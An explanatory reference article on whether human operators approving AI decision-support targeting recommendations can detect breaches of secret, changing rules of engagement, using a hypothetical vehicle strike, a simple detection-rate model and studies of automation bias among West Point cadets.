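# Can human operators check AI recommendations that break rules of engagement they do not know?

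## What are rules of engagement, and what does an operator approve?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a military authority that set out when, where, against whom and with what approval armed forces may use force. They apply alongside international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, which governs conduct during such conflicts. ROE are often stricter than IHL, and armed forces usually keep their current ROE secret.

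Armed forces use AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS), which analyse data and recommend targets or actions. A person, here called the operator whatever their rank, approves or rejects each recommendation. A conflict is any mismatch between a recommendation and the ROE or IHL, whether or not anyone notices it. The operator may miss a conflict because they don't know the rule, or because they know the rule but not the fact that makes it apply.

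### Where the rules come from

*Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US handbook for military lawyers, gives the US joint doctrine definition of rules of engagement (ROE) as directives from a competent military authority that set out the circumstances and limitations under which US forces will start or continue combat with other forces. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), an unclassified template that any country can use, defines the term more broadly. ROE may take the form of an execute order, a deployment order, an operational plan or a standing directive. They govern when forces may shoot, where they may position themselves and which capabilities they may use. Some countries treat ROE as guidance and others as binding commands. ROE do not assign missions or give tactical instructions. They generally do not limit the right of self-defence,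 though some countries let commanders do so.

Rules of engagement come from law, policy and operational need. A commander has to stay within domestic law, IHL and the mission's mandate, which for peace operations is often a UN Security Council resolution, as it was in Haiti and Bosnia. Within these legal limits, a government may adopt a policy of forbidding certain targets or weapons because it wants to influence world opinion, limit escalation or respect the host country's law. A commander may also add restrictions for operational reasons, such as withholding a weapon because its use could provoke an opponent into striking first, or restricting a unit on a training exercise to self-defence so that the exercise does not turn into real fighting.

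The origin of a rule affects how easily someone can guess it. A soldier who has never read the ROE can still work out that hospitals are off limits. But if the ROE include a buffer along a particular border because a foreign ministry recently asked for one, the soldier would have to read them to know about it.

### The law underneath

Three IHL rules matter most for a strike, and the first is distinction. Forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, and must distinguish them from civilians and civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection once they are out of the fight through wounds, sickness or surrender. Under the checklist in Cole and colleagues' handbook, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to enemy military action and destroying or neutralising it would offer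 a definite military advantage in the current circumstances.

Proportionality prohibits an attack where the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test looks forward. It weighs what the attacker expects before the strike, not the count afterwards, so a wrong belief about who is in the building goes straight into the result. (Proportionality in self-defence is a separate idea: use no more force than the threat requires.)

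Taking precautions in attack means taking constant care to spare civilians. The attacker chooses weapons and methods that reduce the harm to them, prefers another target if it offers the same advantage at less risk, warns civilians where circumstances permit, and reassesses if the situation changes. The duty is limited to what is feasible, which NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) explains as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, using all the information reasonably available.

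### Stricter than the law

Rules of engagement (ROE) may be stricter than international humanitarian law (IHL), but they must never permit what it forbids. Any strike that properly drafted ROE permit should therefore be lawful. Many lawful strikes still break the ROE, and an operator who knows IHL well but not the ROE will miss all of these violations.

IHL tolerates some incidental harm to civilians, but Cole and colleagues note that a commander may prohibit any attack with foreseeable collateral damage, or any attack likely to harm children. A commander may also order forces to disable a target that the law would let them destroy. The model rules that Cole and colleagues provide include some on how forces identify a target. One requires visual identification, another requires a set number or combination of methods, such as thermal imaging, electronic intercepts and flight-path data, and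 a third prohibits the use of information from specified sources. An AI-DSS recommendation could therefore rest on an accurate thermal detection of a lawful target and still break the ROE, because that day's rules require visual identification.

### Why the rules are hard to know

The most obvious obstacle is secrecy. The June 2005 version of the US standing ROE was still current as of 2020. Its core text on self-defence is unclassified, but its guidance on maritime, air, land, space and information operations is classified. The document as a whole is SECRET, so *Rules of Engagement* cannot reproduce important parts of it, even though it is written for lawyers. Cole and colleagues report that almost all the reviewers of their template believed real-world ROE must be classified. Classification alone does not keep the rules from an operator with the right clearance, but junior officers seldom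 see the full ROE, according to a textbook chapter, also titled *Rules of Engagement*, by an author at the United States Military Academy.

Many troops get a pocket card, an unclassified summary of the ROE in short sentences. The US handbook chapter states in capitals that the card is no substitute for knowing the ROE, and adds that nobody in a crisis in the field will have time to look at it. Troops must then rely on their training, which works for the stable parts of the ROE, such as what counts as a hostile act, but much less well for a rule issued that morning.

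The rules can change. In the system that Cole and colleagues propose, a commander who wants a new rule sends a request up the chain, the superior authorises or denies it, and a further message implements the decision. Each message repeats the complete list of rules in force, so a commander needs to keep only the latest one. In their example of an invented naval operation, the commander requests one rule allowing force against interference with the mission and another allowing entry into a neighbouring state's territorial sea to stop smugglers. The superior grants the first and refuses the second because the UN Secretary-General has diplomacy under way. The superior's sample reply contains a small error, as its opening paragraph says rule 20C is authorised but the list below it gives 20D.

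US rules also change during an operation. *Rules of Engagement* notes that the ROE may be quite fluid in the first days, and advises lawyers to recheck the message traffic periodically for changes they missed. It suggests printing each new version of the pocket card on a different colour of card and destroying the old ones, or putting an "as of" date on every card.

The current ROE are spread across several sources. According to *Rules of Engagement*, a US military lawyer preparing a briefing on them should consult the standing rules on self-defence, the parts of the standing rules that cover the type of operation, the regional commander's own rules, the rules for the particular mission in its plan or in a separate message, and anything issued since. There are also tables of supplemental measures, which sort permissions by who can grant them: the President or Secretary of Defense, the regional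 commander, or subordinates.

Under those tables, an action that the ROE do not mention may be allowed or restricted, depending on who holds the relevant measure. If the measure belongs to the President, the Secretary or the regional commander, the action is generally restricted until one of them permits it. If it belongs to a subordinate commander, the action is generally allowed until someone restricts it. Cole and colleagues chose a single, strict default: if the ROE do not address an action, commanders must assume they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. Two officers reading different ROE that both omit artillery fire at a target no observer can see could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it is allowed. Under the Sanremo template, such fire needs a rule to authorise it. In the US chapter's example, a task force commander receives ROE that do not restrict it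 and has to add a measure to stop it.

Higher commanders may also retain a rule on the list, so that it applies only once they approve its use, either case by case or for a set period, area or mission. In the naval example, the list permits disabling fire against ships, but a line of amplification under the rule reserves it for the commander of the operation. An operator who misses that line could mistake the rule for permission to fire.

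Rules of engagement can also differ between allies in the same force. The Sanremo template includes a sample chart of what four countries in one naval force may do. Country B may fire warning shots freely, country A needs permission from higher authority, and country C may not fire them at all. Only country D may board a ship that resists, and then only if it expects little resistance. Allies also disagree about the law. NATO's targeting doctrine includes a presumption that, in case of doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation to this presumption, on the ground that customary international law contains no such rule. An American and a European operator looking at the same building could therefore be under different rules about how to treat it when its use is in doubt.

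### From sensor to strike

An operator's approval comes late in the targeting process. NATO doctrine and its US equivalent, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), both describe this process as a cycle of six phases, from the commander's objectives to the assessment of results. A single target is detected in sensor data, nominated, prioritised and approved before the strike.

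Targeting begins with collecting data from satellites, drones and intercepted signals. Intelligence staff run this stage, and the ROE they need mostly cover where aircraft may fly and what they may watch. Next, an analyst or a computer-vision model marks something in the data as, say, a missile launcher. NATO's standard for positive identification has two components, the object's function and its location. Analysts know imagery but may know little about who can authorise a strike.

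The Maven Smart System, an AI-DSS that the company Palantir builds for the US military, grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to search drone video with software. It brings feeds from many sensors onto one map, marks objects that its models detect, and helps staff take a chosen object through the later steps, including the choice of a weapon. The software is therefore involved in most of the steps, but a person still gives the approval.

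Nomination turns the object into a candidate target. Staff build a file that identifies, locates and describes it and explains its function and significance. In the NATO process, the intelligence staff check the file's accuracy. The operations staff then lead a validation to check whether the target fits the commander's objectives, the law and the ROE, and whether the sources are credible. A board chaired by the joint force commander or a delegate carries out the validation, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. More people who know the rules look at the target at this step than at any other. A validated target goes on a target list, or on a restricted list with a note specifying how forces may not engage it, for how long, and who may lift the restriction. Places protected by law or policy, such as hospitals and schools, go on the no-strike list, and forces may not attack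 them without special authority.

During prioritisation, staff match targets with weapons, estimate collateral damage and rank the results for the commander. An AI-DSS can propose both the match and the ranking. Legal advisers also take part. In the US system, the staff judge advocate, the commander's senior military lawyer, advises on how to interpret the ROE in target recommendations and decisions.

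The person who approves an attack must hold what NATO calls target engagement authority. A commander can often delegate it, depending on the type of target, the risk and the expected collateral damage, and an annex to the operation plan records who has it. The operator may hold that authority, or may be a staff officer who passes the recommendation on to someone who does. Either way, the operator accepts five claims with one click: the object is what the label says, it is where the coordinates put it, its surroundings are as the database records them, the ROE allow this attack with this weapon, and this level of command may decide. The screen shows evidence for the first three, but the operator usually has to judge the last two from their own knowledge.

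The crew or unit that carries out the strike does its own detailed planning, and must keep watching and reconsider if circumstances change. Its members will have been briefed on the ROE. Most of what they know about the target comes from the file.

The extent of this review depends on the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about early enough to plan for, either at a scheduled time or on call. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or that staff select, too late to include in the plan, typically within the current 24-hour period. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* calls it a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile, since planners can include most moving targets in a deliberate plan if they have time.

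A dynamic target may already have a file, and may have passed validation weeks ago without making the day's list. A completely unexpected target has no file, so staff have to develop, validate and rank it on the spot. NATO accepts that a commander may need to take more risk with time-sensitive targets. This suggests that whoever is on shift, with an AI-DSS recommendation in front of them, must now deal with the questions a board would have put to its lawyers over several days.

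### One vehicle, three conflicts

In a hypothetical case, an AI-DSS recommends a strike on a vehicle parked beside a walled building. The operator's screen shows an overhead image, the label "military vehicle", the coordinates, a suggested weapon, an estimate of collateral damage, the distance to the nearest site on the no-strike list, and buttons to approve or reject the strike.

In version 1, the image shows a red cross on the roof of the vehicle. Even where the ROE permit attacks on a hostile force, its medical personnel remain protected, and every soldier learns what the emblem means. This is a visible conflict because anyone can see it from the screen and the basic order. The enemy might be misusing the emblem, but that is a reason to stop and ask. An operator who approves the strike anyway may be tired, hurried or too trusting of the software, but is not missing any information.

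In version 2 there is no red cross, and the vehicle really is a military one. The screen shows it 180 metres from a listed site. Yesterday the operator could have approved the strike, but overnight an amendment reserved all strikes within 300 metres of a listed site for a higher commander. This is a rule-dependent conflict, because the facts are on the screen but only someone who knows the rule would recognise the conflict. Approving the strike without asking the higher commander breaches the rules of engagement, even though the strike may well be lawful under IHL and the commander might have said yes.

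In version 3 the walled building is a school. It used to be a barracks, and the database still records it as one. The no-strike list therefore omits it, the screen shows no listed site within several kilometres, and the collateral damage estimate comes out low because the software counts no civilians behind the wall. This is a fact-dependent conflict. Knowing the rule does not help, because the operator does not know that the building is a school. Even with the amended ROE open on the desk, they could work through the Sanremo checklist line by line, starting with whether the ROE give authority for the attack and whether the objective is on a no-strike or restricted list, and find no problem.

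The three labels are specific to this reference, not terms of military doctrine. They describe how a conflict looks to a particular person at a particular screen, so the label for the same conflict can change. If the software displayed a warning that strikes within 300 metres of a listed site now need higher approval, version 2 would become a visible conflict. If someone corrected the database entry in version 3, the screen would show a listed site a few metres from the vehicle, and the operator would need to know the amended rule to recognise the conflict, as in version 2.

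## What would make the operator's approval a real check?

An operator's approval is a real check on whether a recommendation breaks the rules of engagement or international humanitarian law if the operator is more likely to object when it does than when it doesn't. If the operator would approve in both cases, the approval attaches a person's name to the decision but doesn't show whether the rules permit the strike.

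### What the operator needs

An operator can catch a recommendation that breaks a rule only if they have the fact that makes the rule apply, knowledge of the rule, time to connect the two, authority to refuse, and a judgment they did not take from the software. If an operator has a 90% chance of meeting each condition, and the chances are independent, they will meet all five only about 59% of the time. Operators usually notice when they are short of time, but they may not know that they are missing a fact or a rule.

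*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection. The overseer looks for cues that something is wrong until there is enough evidence to step in. A cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The framework lists violations of domain-specific rules among these cues. In version 2 of the vehicle example, the 180 metres on the screen is a cue only to someone who knows about the overnight amendment. In version 3, the screen shows no cue because the school is recorded as a barracks.

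The operator needs time to recall the rule, compare it with the facts and perhaps ask someone. Faster software does not necessarily leave more time for this. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that if AI were used in nuclear early warning, as some propose, the time staff must spend verifying a fast output could cancel the time it saved. They call time scarcity inherent when the situation imposes it, as a missile's flight of under 30 minutes does, and induced when superiors press staff to keep pace with the machine. A commander can end induced scarcity with an order.

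An operator needs more than a reject button to be able to refuse a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues list skill and willingness to intervene alongside formal permission, and ask separately whether an intervention is feasible in the situation. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software may expect personal blame if the override goes wrong, while one who goes along with it can blame the machine. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an earlier account with four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The last two are easy to leave out of a procedure, but an operator who is exhausted, or whose unit rewards a high number of approved targets, could have all the relevant knowledge and still not object.

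The software can also influence the operator who is supposed to check it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation more than its accuracy warrants. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that anchoring contributes to this bias, since people who start from a recommendation tend to reach a judgment close to it. They also cite "what you see is all there is", psychologist Daniel Kahneman's phrase for the habit of building the best story from the information at hand and ignoring what is missing. In version 3, the operator sees no listed site nearby on the screen and could easily conclude that none exists.

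One remedy is to ask for the operator's judgment before showing them the software's recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy over using the AI as an adviser. This probably helps with conflicts the operator can recognise, but it doesn't help an operator who has not read the amendment, because they will consult version 2 and conclude that the strike is allowed.

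### Meaningful human control

Most of these conditions appeared earlier in the debate about "meaningful human control", a phrase that entered arguments over autonomous weapons through *Killer Robots* (2013). Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, published the paper in response to a 2011 doctrine note from the UK Ministry of Defence. According to the note, a human-authorised attack on a target found by an unmanned aircraft would comply with IHL if the human believed, on the information available, that it met IHL and the current ROE. Letting the aircraft fire on its own would then be "only a small technical step", according to the note.

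Article 36 answered that humans must have meaningful control over each individual attack, and gave three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information, a human must start the attack by a positive action, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The information has to cover the target area, why the object was suggested as a target, the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. This list is explicitly not exhaustive, but it consists of facts and does not include knowledge of the ROE, so an operator could have everything on it and still approve the strike in version 2.

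*Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo by the organisation Article 36 for diplomats meeting in Geneva, describes control that is not meaningful as a person pressing a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. Article 36 (2015) set the baseline for control as more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on before people agreed on what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it using the philosophy of moral responsibility. They propose two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and apply them to the whole system of people and machines.

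Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On his account, a person who knows something would not have believed it if it were false, and would still have believed it in other circumstances where it was true. In an example they adapt, a viewer sees Federer beat Nadal at Wimbledon, unaware that rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final. Federer does go on to win. The viewer's belief that he wins this year is true, but they would have held it even if he had lost. Similarly, an operator who approves a permitted strike without knowing the rules of engagement makes the correct decision, but would have approved the strike even if the rules had forbidden it.

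Tracking has two parts. People's beliefs must follow the relevant facts, such as whether children are present at a target, and the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. Version 3 fails the first part because the operator would believe there were no children behind the wall whether or not there were any. Version 2 fails the second because, although the operator's beliefs about the site are accurate, the approval does not respond to the higher commander's decision to reserve authority over such strikes.

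Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail even when nobody acts in bad faith. The programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. A similar failure could explain version 3 if the database's maintainers know that its entries are years old and the operator assumes they are current.

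Both accounts started from weapons that select and attack targets on their own. An AI-DSS is designed to leave the decision to a person, but Amoroso and colleagues argue that this doesn't by itself satisfy the demand for human control. The person is there as a fail-safe, to catch errors the software cannot, and a person without the time or means to verify its output gives only a "procedural façade of control". Under their extended requirement, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's inferences are true, form well-informed judgments about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter the advice.

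To achieve this, they recommend interfaces that fit human cognitive limits, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training in "reflective skepticism". These measures mostly address the weaknesses of AI and the ways people defer to it. They would help an operator doubt the label "military vehicle", but even an operator who is very sceptical of the software could still fail to object when it breaks a rule they have never read.

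### Where the authors disagree

Part of the dispute is over what humans are supposed to control. The advocacy group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to drop the reference to individual attacks, so the phrase could equally refer to control over weapon systems or their critical functions. A force could control a system well in general, by testing it and limiting where it operates, while its operators have little control over any particular strike.

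Scholars also disagree about when the human decision has to come. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contrast Peter Asaro, who holds that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack, with Mark Roorda, who thinks commanders can keep sufficient control by following NATO's targeting procedures beforehand. They partly agree with Roorda because a person can control an outcome from a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures ensure commanders understand the systems they deploy. If Roorda is right, the validation board could check the ROE, and the operator would not need to repeat that check when approving the attack. That works best for deliberate targets under stable rules, and badly when a target appeared an hour ago or the rules were amended after the board met.

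Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, thinks the emphasis on control is a mistake. She distinguishes control, which is about whether a human can intervene in time, from judgment, which is about whether they can assess a target's lawfulness in its context. She argues that a person who authorises a target profile assembled by the system has not made a legal assessment, but that software that only displays information can leave judgment intact. A display-only tool would also give the operator less to anchor on, because it makes no recommendation. It would not help in version 3 if it drew on the same database, because it too would show a barracks.

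Davidovic (2026) goes further in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*. She concludes that when agents built on large language models choose, interpret and combine the battlefield data, a final human sign-off is "little more than window-dressing". She compares the person who signs off to a prosecutor whose police officer has left out the suspect's video-supported alibi. The prosecutor writes the charge, but it is wrong mostly because of what the officer chose to pass on.

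The comparison closely fits fact-dependent conflicts. It is less convincing as a claim about all final approvals, because a prosecutor can ask for the rest of the file, and an operator with the raw imagery and time to examine it can sometimes do the same. Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear to what extent armed forces have adopted such agents. The underlying problem predates them, since an outdated database can also leave an operator without a relevant fact.

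Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but she would rather rely on testing, doctrine, training and the US policy standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" than give the human more control. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick when a catapult launches an F/A-18, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can. This is a good example of a task where human intervention makes errors more likely, but its goal is fixed and measurable. Rules of engagement can change overnight because of diplomacy that no sensor detects, and a test completed before deployment cannot cover a rule issued afterwards.

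Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, prefers the term "human agency", meaning the capacity to make choices and act, which people and machines come to share as they interact. She argues that a person at the end of the process provides only nominal control, and that looking only at that person diverts attention from earlier stages such as data preparation. Applying her argument to version 3 would mean also looking at whoever maintains the no-strike list.

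Some of these authors want human judgment for different reasons. Davidovic lists four that people have in mind: safety, attributing responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability. On some views, an approval could serve dignity or responsibility without catching any errors. Whether it catches errors is a narrower question that can be put in numbers.

### The test in numbers

Let p be the share of recommendations in conflict with the rules. Let h be the chance that the operator objects when there is a conflict, and f the chance that they object when there is none. An objection here means anything that stops the approval. Conflicts that get through make up p(1 − h) of all recommendations, and sound recommendations that get through make up (1 − p)(1 − f). So the share of approved recommendations still in conflict is:

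p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If h equals f, the factor (1 − h) appears in every term and cancels, leaving p / [p + (1 − p)], which equals p. Approved recommendations are then exactly as likely to be in conflict as recommendations nobody has looked at.

The table applies this to 1,000 recommendations, of which 2% are in conflict. All the numbers are invented.

| | Operator who can recognise conflicts (h = 80%, f = 5%) | Operator who cannot (h = 5%, f = 5%) |
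|---|---|---|
| 20 recommendations in conflict | 16 stopped, 4 approved | 1 stopped, 19 approved |
| 980 recommendations not in conflict | 49 stopped, 931 approved | 49 stopped, 931 approved |
| Total approved | 935 | 950 |
| Share of approvals in conflict | 0.4% | 2% |

The first operator rejects 65 recommendations, 16 of them correctly, while the second rejects 50, only one of them correctly. A supervisor who counted only rejections would see little difference between them. To know whether its approvals are a check, a unit therefore has to estimate h and f separately, for instance by planting known conflicts in an exercise.

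The chance of a needless objection matters as well as the chance of a correct one, because an operator who rejects every recommendation blocks permitted strikes along with forbidden ones. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that oversight at its most demanding reduces both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces. The test is a looser version of Nozick's two conditions. A high h means the operator would usually object if the strike were forbidden, and a low f means they would usually approve if it were permitted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this kind of loosening, since they accept that in practice people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability.

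### Applying it to the vehicle

In version 1, with the red cross on the roof, h can be high and f low, because any trained soldier should object to the emblem and has no such reason to object to a vehicle without it. Approval is therefore informative if the operator looks. If the operator approves whatever the software recommends, h and f are both zero, and even visible conflicts are as common among approved recommendations as among all recommendations.

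In version 2, suppose the operator has not heard about the overnight amendment. The screen shows what it would have shown yesterday for the same vehicle in the same place, and the operator believes the same rules, so they are equally likely to object on both days. An objection would have been a false alarm yesterday but would be correct today. So h equals f, and the approval carries no information about whether the strike breaks the new rule. A one-line briefing on the amendment would change this result, but the operator's experience, care and integrity do not, because they are the same on both days.

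The same reasoning applies to version 3, except that it compares two buildings instead of two days. The operator would see the same screen for a real barracks and for the school recorded as a barracks. Here a briefing on the rules leaves h equal to f, and only new information, such as a recent image of the playground or a call to someone who knows the area, can make them differ.

The result holds exactly only when nothing the operator reacts to is correlated with the conflict. Suppose the operator in version 2 habitually questions any strike within 500 metres of a listed site. They would object to every strike inside the new 300-metre limit, and needlessly to those between 300 and 500 metres, so across a whole shift their h would exceed their f. Ordinary caution can substitute for rules that protect things people are already careful about, but it can hardly substitute for a diplomatic border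 buffer or a ban on one source of information.

### What an uninformed operator can still do

Operators check for more than obscure amendments, and a person who catches a red cross has done something valuable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 recommendations include 20 visible conflicts and 20 rule-dependent ones, and that the operator stops 80% of the visible conflicts and 5% of everything else. They stop 16 visible conflicts and one rule-dependent conflict, and approve 1,885 recommendations. The share in conflict falls from 2% of all recommendations to 1.2% of those approved, and the share with visible conflicts falls from 1% to 0.2%.

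The share with a rule-dependent conflict stays at 1%. Anyone who looked only at the overall figure would see that the check removes a good part of the problem, and might assume that it works on every kind of conflict. An armed force should therefore measure h for each kind separately. This operator is useful, but it would be wrong to cite their approval as evidence that a strike complied with the current ROE.

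Operators can also refer doubtful cases upward. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, someone overseeing individual outputs can flag a risk they cannot deal with themselves to another layer of oversight. Referral works well when operators know that they don't know the current rules. For example, an operator who knows that the ROE changed overnight, but has not seen the text, can hold every strike the change might affect until someone who has read it replies.

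Without some such prompt, the operator has no reason to doubt the strike in version 2, so they are no more likely to refer it upward than any other. If the operator refers 5% of recommendations regardless of whether they conflict with the rule, about 5% of the rule-dependent conflicts will reach someone who can recognise them. To raise that to 80%, the operator would have to refer 80% of all recommendations. A standing instruction to refer any strike within 500 metres of a listed site is far more efficient, but someone who knows the rules has to write it, and it gives the operator some of the knowledge they lacked.

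Referral can also weaken the check if each person relies on the other. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process and found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two designated overseers. In targeting, the operator might assume the higher headquarters has checked the ROE, while the headquarters assumes the operator has checked the target.

Delay can also help, and Amoroso and colleagues recommend designing systems to slow down at high-stakes decisions. During a pause, a legal adviser can review the strike, a database correction can arrive, or a civilian can walk into view. Even an operator who rejected half of the 1,000 recommendations at random would approve ten conflicts instead of twenty. The share of approvals in conflict would still be 2%, and the force would have given up 490 permitted strikes to avoid ten forbidden ones. Whether that is a good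 trade depends on what the missed targets go on to do and how much harm the forbidden strikes would have caused. If someone uses the pause to look up the rule or get a fresh image, the force can give up fewer permitted strikes for each forbidden one it avoids, because h can rise without f rising by as much.

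## Do soldiers follow wrong AI recommendations in experiments?

To measure how often operators object to bad recommendations and to good ones, researchers must show them both and know which is which. Several teams have recently tried something close to this with cadets and serving personnel. The participants mostly did not defer to the software, which may surprise readers of the legal literature on military AI. But when the advice was wrong, they could usually examine the evidence themselves, and they knew the rule they had to apply.

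### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias, or relying too much on automated recommendations, leads to errors of commission and omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, sometimes despite seeing evidence against it. In version 1 of the vehicle example, an operator makes this error if they see the red cross on the roof but approve the strike because the software recommended it. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alert. In version 3, the screen shows no listed site nearby, so an operator who could have asked for a recent image of the walled building might see no reason to. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes harms from automation bias ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

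Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the crew had dismissed a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

Both terms compare a person's reliance on the advice with its accuracy, so an acceptance rate means little without knowing how often the advice was right. Someone who accepts nine recommendations out of ten relies on the system too much if it is right half the time, and may rely on it too little if it is right 99 times out of 100.

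Legal and ethical writing about military AI has worried mostly about automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that scholars assume this bias so often that the assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom, although research on other high-risk decisions suggests that people are often reluctant to rely on machines. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, give an example of what pessimists fear, a commander who follows a targeting suggestion without confirming that it fits the rules of engagement. They write that someone might do this because people save mental effort where they can and may feel less guilty about a bad outcome if they share responsibility with a machine.

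### A little knowledge of AI

The largest of these experiments used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) asked 9,000 adults to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The sample included 1,000 people from each of nine countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

Participants first learned which features distinguished the two kinds of aircraft. They practised on five images with no time limit and were told after each one whether they were right. Ten more images followed, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden. The last five were harder than the first five. After each answer, participants usually received advice from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could then keep their answer or switch. The survey described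 this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this interpretation, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge have learned where it fails.

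There is less evidence for the last part than the smooth curve suggests. The average score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so few participants scored near the top. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Some people who switched were correcting a mistake rather than being misled, since the advice was right about as often as it was wrong. Many had good reason to take advice from anyone, because the average participant got 2.65 of the five practice images right, hardly better than tossing a coin. A higher rate of switching among people with a little knowledge of AI may well reflect overconfidence in the software, but the rate alone doesn't establish that they relied on it too much.

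The study measured knowledge of AI, which is separate from knowledge of the rules of engagement. An officer may understand well how image classifiers fail and still not know that the rules were amended that morning.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a required course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

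One paper reports that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. A regression later in the paper gives 8.3% and 18.2%. The two pairs of figures differ mainly because they have different denominators.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
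| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of the half in which the advice was wrong (estimate) | about 8% | about 18% |
| Regression on wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 516 rounds appear to be all the easier rounds in which cadets had AI advice, since 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received advice in 44% of them, which gives about 519. The advice was right in about half of the 516, so those rounds could not have counted as automation bias. Dividing by only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the percentages.

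The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. Its 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians. The higher pair of figures better measures how often wrong advice changed someone's mind. Wrong advice changed the cadets' minds less than half as often as the civilians' in both pairs.

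The figures for algorithm aversion need more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 of the same 516 rounds. If the advice was right in about 258 of those rounds, the cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe because they were otherwise fairly open to AI.

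This is probably because advice counted as followed only when a cadet switched to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then got the same answer from the AI had nothing to switch, but seems to have been counted as rejecting correct advice. Cadets got 77% of the practice images right. If they did equally well in these rounds, the cadet was wrong and the AI right in only about 59 of them, and cadets switched in about 29 of those, or roughly half. The true share could be well above or below half, since their accuracy may have been different under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer.

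The count of automation bias has a similar gap. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft and then saw the AI make the same mistake would have no reason to switch, and so would not count as biased, even though the AI had confirmed the error. The 8.3% therefore measures how often cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one, and leaves out any errors that the AI made them more confident in.

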